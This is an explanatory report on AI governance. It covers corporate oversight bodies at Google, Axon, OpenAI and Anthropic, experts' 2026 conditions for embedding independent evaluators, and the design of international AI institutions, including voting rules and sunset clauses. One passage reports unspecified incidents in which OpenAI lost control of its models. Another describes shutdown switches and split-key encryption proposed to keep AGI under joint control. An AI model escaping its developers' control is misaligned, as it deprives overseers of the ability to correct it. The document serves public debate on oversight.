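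Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019, with eight members who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew, and Google abolished the council nine days after announcing it. The episode provides little evidence about whether outside advice works, but it shows that a company can easily close an advisory body it created.

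Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras. In 2019 its ethics board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, because the technology was unreliable and worked worse for some ethnic groups. Axon agreed, so the board's advice kept the product off the market, at least for a time. In December 2025, more than three years after most of the board had left, police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list.

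In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Within days nine of the twelve board members had resigned over the plan and Axon had paused it. Resigning publicly was the strongest pressure the members could put on the company, but they could do it only once.

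OpenAI's committee has much more formal power. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, whose decisions it was supposed to check. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. In 2025 OpenAI confirmed this authority in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to be satisfied with its new corporate structure. These agreements are harder for OpenAI to abandon than a promise to the public.

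Kolter would not tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Its role in OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is also unclear. Keeping the details of a dangerous capability secret is reasonable, but it is harder to justify hiding whether the committee has ever stopped a release. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether it reviews releases carefully.

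Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses members of the company's board of directors, and by July 2026 it had appointed a majority of them, according to Yoshino and Lemos. The Trust can't order the company to hold back a model, but the directors it appointed could, or they could replace the chief executive. Yoshino and Lemos call the Trust "genuinely innovative" but complain that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve terms of only one year, and shareholders have poorly understood powers to override it. They also cite another member of the Oversight Board, Suzanne Nossel, who has pointed out that nobody enforces the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models.

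The right to dismiss a chief executive can be difficult to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The directors had acted within their legal powers, but they had few allies and had given almost no public explanation. Anthropic's directors might do better if they ever had to overrule management, but they would face similar pressure from staff and investors.

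OpenAI's committee comes closest to holding its company to account, because it can stop the release of a particular model without dismissing anyone. Meta's Board explains its decisions better. None of these companies has given a body the power to stop a release and also required it to publish its reasons.

### What the experts asked for in September 2026

Any such board needs reliable evidence, and most of it comes from the company's own staff. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella made similar calls.

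More than 100 experts responded on 18 September with five conditions, set out in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks every frontier AI company to let independent evaluators examine its models, its serious incidents, and how it trains, deploys and supervises its systems. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

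1. *Independence.* AI companies must not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. The evaluators decide what their reports say.
2. *Different views.* Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. *Openness.* Evaluators can speak promptly to the company's directors and publish their findings. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
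4. *Protection from retaliation.* A company must not punish evaluators for unflattering results, and their funding should be secure even if it is angry.
5. *Access.* Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar work can see, except for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders, and should be able to talk to staff alone.

These terms are much stricter than the ones METR accepted when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in August, since Anthropic could veto that whole review. They are also stricter than Meta's bylaws, which let the company decide whether a panel's request for information is reasonable.

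David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led an alignment evaluation team at Anthropic, signed the call for independent watchdogs because he thinks companies should not be "grading their own homework" on catastrophic risks. He told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, that OpenAI had not disclosed all the incidents in which it lost control of its models. He said the companies are afraid of such incidents and would prefer standard rules for the whole industry. If so, they may accept conditions that each would resist if they applied to it alone.

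Many of the signatories run organisations that could be paid to do this work. That doesn't make the conditions wrong, and several, such as the ban on payments that depend on the result, would limit what evaluators could earn by being lenient. But the AI Evaluator Forum is a coalition of evaluators, so somebody else should probably decide who qualifies as an evaluator.

Under the letter's proposal, evaluators would inspect, report and publish, but the company would still decide whether to release a model. The third condition could still make a body like OpenAI's committee more effective, because the committee would hear about a dangerous model directly from people whose pay didn't depend on releasing it. If the evaluators also published their warning, the committee would find it much harder to approve the release without giving a reason.

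The signatories describe embedded evaluators as a supplement to other outside scrutiny, and want somebody to standardise and enforce conditions like theirs. Some evaluators have begun to use a common set of terms, called AEF-1. But a company can still invite evaluators one year and not the next, unless a law or a long contract guarantees their place.

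## Should there be one world body or several, and who should have a vote?

A law that gives independent evaluators access to a Californian company would not give them access to one in Beijing. Governments that want the same limits everywhere need an international agreement, which they could already negotiate through several bodies, including the UN, the OECD, the G7 and WAICO. Some scholars want one central organisation, while others would rather connect the existing ones. This choice matters less than it seems for a rule that delays the release of a model, because such a rule would not last long if the United States or China opposed it. It matters more to the other 190 or so countries, which would have to accept the results.

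### One organisation or many?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) looks for lessons in how governments have organised international governance of other subjects. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental governance is spread across hundreds of separate agreements.

Separate bodies can work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016. Something similar could happen if a development organisation urged AI companies to publish their models for anyone to download while a security organisation urged them to keep the same models private. A central body would still face that disagreement, but it would have the authority to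 settle it. Taking part would also be cheaper, which matters to small countries that can't send experts to every meeting.

When there are many organisations, a government can also choose the one most likely to give it what it wants. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, which they moved from a UN trade and development body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. Such "forum shopping" isn't always harmful. When talks on landmines stalled, campaigners and sympathetic governments left and wrote their own treaty banning the mines.

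The main arguments against a central body are that it would be slow to create and hard to repair. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The round of talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut, though it also covered many more subjects. With a central body, companies would need to lobby only one organisation, and a public failure could discredit the idea of governing AI internationally.

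A central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States left anyway in 2020, rejoined, and left again in 2026.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than many separate ones, but a badly designed one could be worse and very hard to replace. They advised governments to watch whether the existing organisations conflict, cooperate and fill gaps on their own. Those organisations have since done poorly at filling gaps, as none of them can yet inspect a data centre or delay an AI system's release.

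Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, agree that the existing system is weak but would strengthen it instead of starting again. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, yet fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on the practical tools. The G20 countries all endorse "fairness" in AI, but the EU treats it as a reason to restrict facial recognition, while China permits software that recognises people's ethnicity. Roberts and colleagues doubt that a new organisation would remove such disagreements. They want existing organisations to share information, divide up the work and follow common goals based on expert advice. The OECD could supply that advice for now, preferably at the request of the G20, which had already given it similar work on international tax.

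Climate policy is the precedent for a loose network of bodies. After the Copenhagen summit failed in 2009, governments relied less on one global bargain and more on separate promises by countries, cities and companies. This allows progress in one place when talks stall in another. Partial participation still helps in climate policy, but it can fail in AI policy. Emissions cuts by 50 countries slow warming even if ten others make none. But if 50 countries delay a dangerous model and one lets its company publish it, everybody can download it. A loose network therefore suits problems such as biased hiring software much better than it suits the most dangerous models.

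By 2026 international AI institutions seemed to be forming two groups. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored 15 bodies and agreements on how much they emphasise different principles. They added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted those for rights and safety. The EU AI Act scored −2, the UN's panel and Dialogue 0, and WAICO +2. Bodies that admit only countries with shared values tended to emphasise rights and safety.

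The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argue that no established body combined WAICO's open membership with its focus on sovereignty and development. The gap may be narrower than they suggest, because UNESCO's recommendation is also open to every country and scored +1. They scored WAICO a month before its founding, so they had to rely on China's stated plans. WAICO's first members did turn out to be politically mixed. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Brazil and Indonesia as well as Russia and Venezuela.

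### Who gets in?

A body that included every country would have the best claim to represent the world, but it would have to satisfy the governments that want the weakest rules.

A club of selected countries is easier to start than a body open to all. A club limited to countries with frontier developers would have few members besides the United States and China, so *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative proposal from the research organisation Forethought, picks nine founders on other grounds. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of chips. The proposal leaves Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, out of the founding group to improve the chance that China joins later.

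This club would both regulate AI and pay one or more companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would need the club's permission to train any other model with more than 10^27 operations.

A third possibility is to begin with the United States and China, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does. One reason is that rules are quicker to change when fewer governments have to agree. Scher and colleagues expect that the two countries could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else to join.

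The US and Chinese governments have only started to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Shortly before a November summit in Shenzhen, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) described plans to share testing methods and open a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Both measures would help the rivals avoid misunderstandings without requiring them to give up control of anything.

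### Who could block a 90-day delay?

Suppose the members are voting on a rule that would delay a model's release by 90 days if it answers more than one harmful request in ten thousand. American companies would have the most to lose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a delay that only American companies obeyed would use up more than 40% of their lead.

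The table shows who could stop the rule from passing.

| Members | Consensus | Two-thirds, one vote each | Two-thirds, weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 193 UN members | Any country | Any 65 countries | Any group with more than a third of the votes |
| Forethought's club of nine founders | Any founder | Any four founders | The United States alone, which would have 52% |
| The United States and China | Either | Either | Either, if their votes are equal |

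Consensus becomes much harder as membership grows. If each country had a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, two countries would agree 98% of the time and nine would agree 91% of the time, but all 193 UN members would agree only 14% of the time (0.99^193). Real objections aren't independent, and the United States or China is far more likely to object than Fiji.

If each UN member had one vote and the delay needed a two-thirds majority, the United States and China would need 63 allies to block it. The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, could pass it without them. But two-thirds of the UN's members can represent less than a tenth of the world's people, and the leading AI powers would be unlikely to join on those terms. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the treaty banning landmines, for instance.

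Weighted voting is meant to keep powerful countries in an institution. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions, which need 85%. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* bases its proposed AGI club on Intelsat, which built and ran the first global satellite network. According to the paper, Intelsat members' votes depended on how much they used the system. Votes in the AGI club would depend on investment. Eight of the founders would share 15% of the equity, all countries in good standing would share 10%, and other buyers could have 23%.

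With 52% of the votes, the United States could make most decisions alone. Forethought argues that real influence over just a few decisions would give other countries most of the benefits. One of these decisions is when to deploy a model, which would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. This reverses the default in the earlier question, because a model would stay unreleased until the members approved it. Any four founders, even the four smallest, could hold back a model that the United States wanted to release, so the default can matter more than how many votes each country has.

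Companies could buy some of the remaining 23% but would not get votes. If they bought all of it and the club counted only the other 77%, the American share of the vote would rise to 52/77, or about 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The smaller founders would then depend entirely on the rule requiring their separate agreement, which the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits.

Some writers would welcome more vetoes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that would work only under rules the major powers had approved. Any one of those powers could stop development by refusing, which might be justified when a mistake could affect everyone. In the meantime, a basic set of rules could protect each country's ordinary uses of AI. But according to the paper, a major state would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely,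 and might start making its own chips instead.

### How much should it cover?

A body that dealt only with catastrophic risks from frontier models would affect few companies, but many governments would see little benefit to themselves. Each subject added to its remit would attract supporters but also create another source of disagreement. The table gives some likely reactions.

| Added subject | Who would have more reason to join | What would become harder |
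|---|---|---|
| Training and access to AI | Countries without large AI companies | Rich members would have to pay for it and share technology |
| Discrimination and privacy | EU governments, human rights groups | The EU and China disagree about facial recognition |
| Jobs | Trade unions, countries that sell call-centre and office work | Members have very different labour laws |
| Simpler AI systems | People whom hiring or benefits software has treated unfairly | Inspectors would have thousands of companies to watch |
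| Military AI | Countries that fear autonomous weapons | Military powers would have to limit or reveal their own weapons |

If five subjects each had an independent 90% chance of agreement, a package that required governments to accept all five would have a 59% chance (0.9^5). But a package can also make trades possible. A government that gains nothing from a limit on frontier models may accept it in return for computing time. Adding a subject helps when one side wants something that the other can easily provide, which is often true of access to AI but not of facial recognition.

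The UN's experience supports the same conclusion. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI skills, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Talks on autonomous weapons had begun a decade earlier. Governments did not agree to start developing rules for these weapons until November 2026, and they left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

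Leaving out military AI is therefore the quickest way to start, and both WAICO and the UN's scientific panel have done so. But this leaves a large gap, because a model that finds weaknesses in software is useful to both a hospital's security team and an army. One compromise would be to cover every large training run, whoever ordered it, and leave battlefield use to other talks, though armed forces would still resist inspectors at their data centres.

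A narrow scope can also make governments more willing to risk losing a vote. Early international organisations usually required unanimity, but technical unions, which dealt with limited subjects, began to decide by majority in the nineteenth century. A country might accept being outvoted on how to test a model more easily than on how much unemployment to tolerate.

### Countries without large AI companies

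At WAICO's launch, António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua. The strongest argument for this is that a dangerous model could harm people in Kenya as easily as people in California, but only Californians can vote for the politicians who regulate its developer. Poorer countries may also have less money to repair the damage.

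Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, suggest that the UN consult countries on how much global risk from AI is acceptable and open companies' safety plans to international scrutiny. They don't think the UN has the technical ability to regulate frontier models itself. They want the UN to amplify weaker countries' voices, press for a fair share of the benefits and help governments that lack expertise write their own rules.

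Existing institutions differ in how much they emphasize closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Of the eight Western or like-minded bodies and agreements that Guey and colleagues scored on this, six got zero and none got the top score. The UN bodies, UNESCO, the African Union and the BRICS group all got the top score.

Forethought's club would give non-members some money but very little power. It would divide half of the non-members' 10% equally between countries and half by population. If every country qualified, Kenya would get about 0.06%. India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would get about 0.9%, less than the 1% needed for a seat on the board. India could buy more, but most poor countries couldn't afford to. Forethought admits that its choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country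 from making all the decisions.

The Montreal Protocol offers a better compromise. Its members can tighten limits on a chemical by a two-thirds vote if that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI body could require separate majorities of the countries that host frontier developers and those that don't. Poorer countries could then block a bad rule but not impose one. If only the United States and China counted as hosts, each would still have a veto, because a majority of two is two. With five hosts, three would be a majority, so no single host would have a veto.

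### Could the body itself become too powerful?

A strong world body might keep those now ahead in AI permanently ahead. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, for example, American companies could keep selling existing models that a new company in India or Brazil would not be allowed to match. Roberts and colleagues add that an AI agency would be easier to capture than the IAEA, because large technology companies have so much money at stake in the AI agency's rules.

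A body that builds AI itself could be even more dangerous. Forethought wants its club to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, so that it can slow down without a rival overtaking it, but lists concentration of power among its main worries about the plan. To guard against an American takeover, it suggests giving the leader of each founding country a switch that could shut down the data centres. Each country would also hold part of an encrypted model, which would work only if two-thirds of them agreed to unlock it. But half the computing power would still be in the United States, and nobody knows whether these safeguards would stop a determined government.

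Supporters of a world body usually reply that power may become concentrated without one, perhaps in the hands of the one to ten people who, according to Scher and colleagues, could control superintelligence. They think joint control by several countries, narrow legal powers and openness would reduce the danger of their own treaty concentrating power. Weighing these two dangers against each other is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it isn't, the world would have accepted extensive monitoring to prevent something that was not about to happen.

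One safeguard is a sunset clause, under which the body's powers expire unless members renew them. Forethought would replace its first treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent. Under its temporary agreement of 1964, the American member had 61% of the votes, but the permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped every member at 40%. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, so countries without nuclear weapons could have refused to renew it until the nuclear powers disarmed. But they lost that leverage in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

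Five years after AGI might also be too late, since a country that already controlled such a system would have little reason to give up votes. For safety limits, a fixed date could be too early, and the limits could expire just when they were most needed. Members could let the body's special powers lapse on a set date but keep each safety limit until they agreed it was safe to lift. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that states may trust an exit condition more if a similar one has worked in an earlier treaty.

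The body could also publish its votes and the reasons for its decisions. If it delayed a model because the model could help make a pathogen, it would have to keep the method secret, but it could still reveal which threshold the model had crossed and which countries had disagreed. Outsiders could then see whether it treated American and Chinese companies alike.

Companies and governments would also need a fast way to appeal. A ruling that took six months would come too late to lift a 90-day delay. Suspending every delay during an appeal would be worse, because any company could then release a dangerous model just by appealing. A separate panel could keep the delay in place and rule within, say, 30 days. Its members would need fixed terms and an appointment process that no single country could block. Otherwise the panel could stop working, as the WTO's appeals body did.
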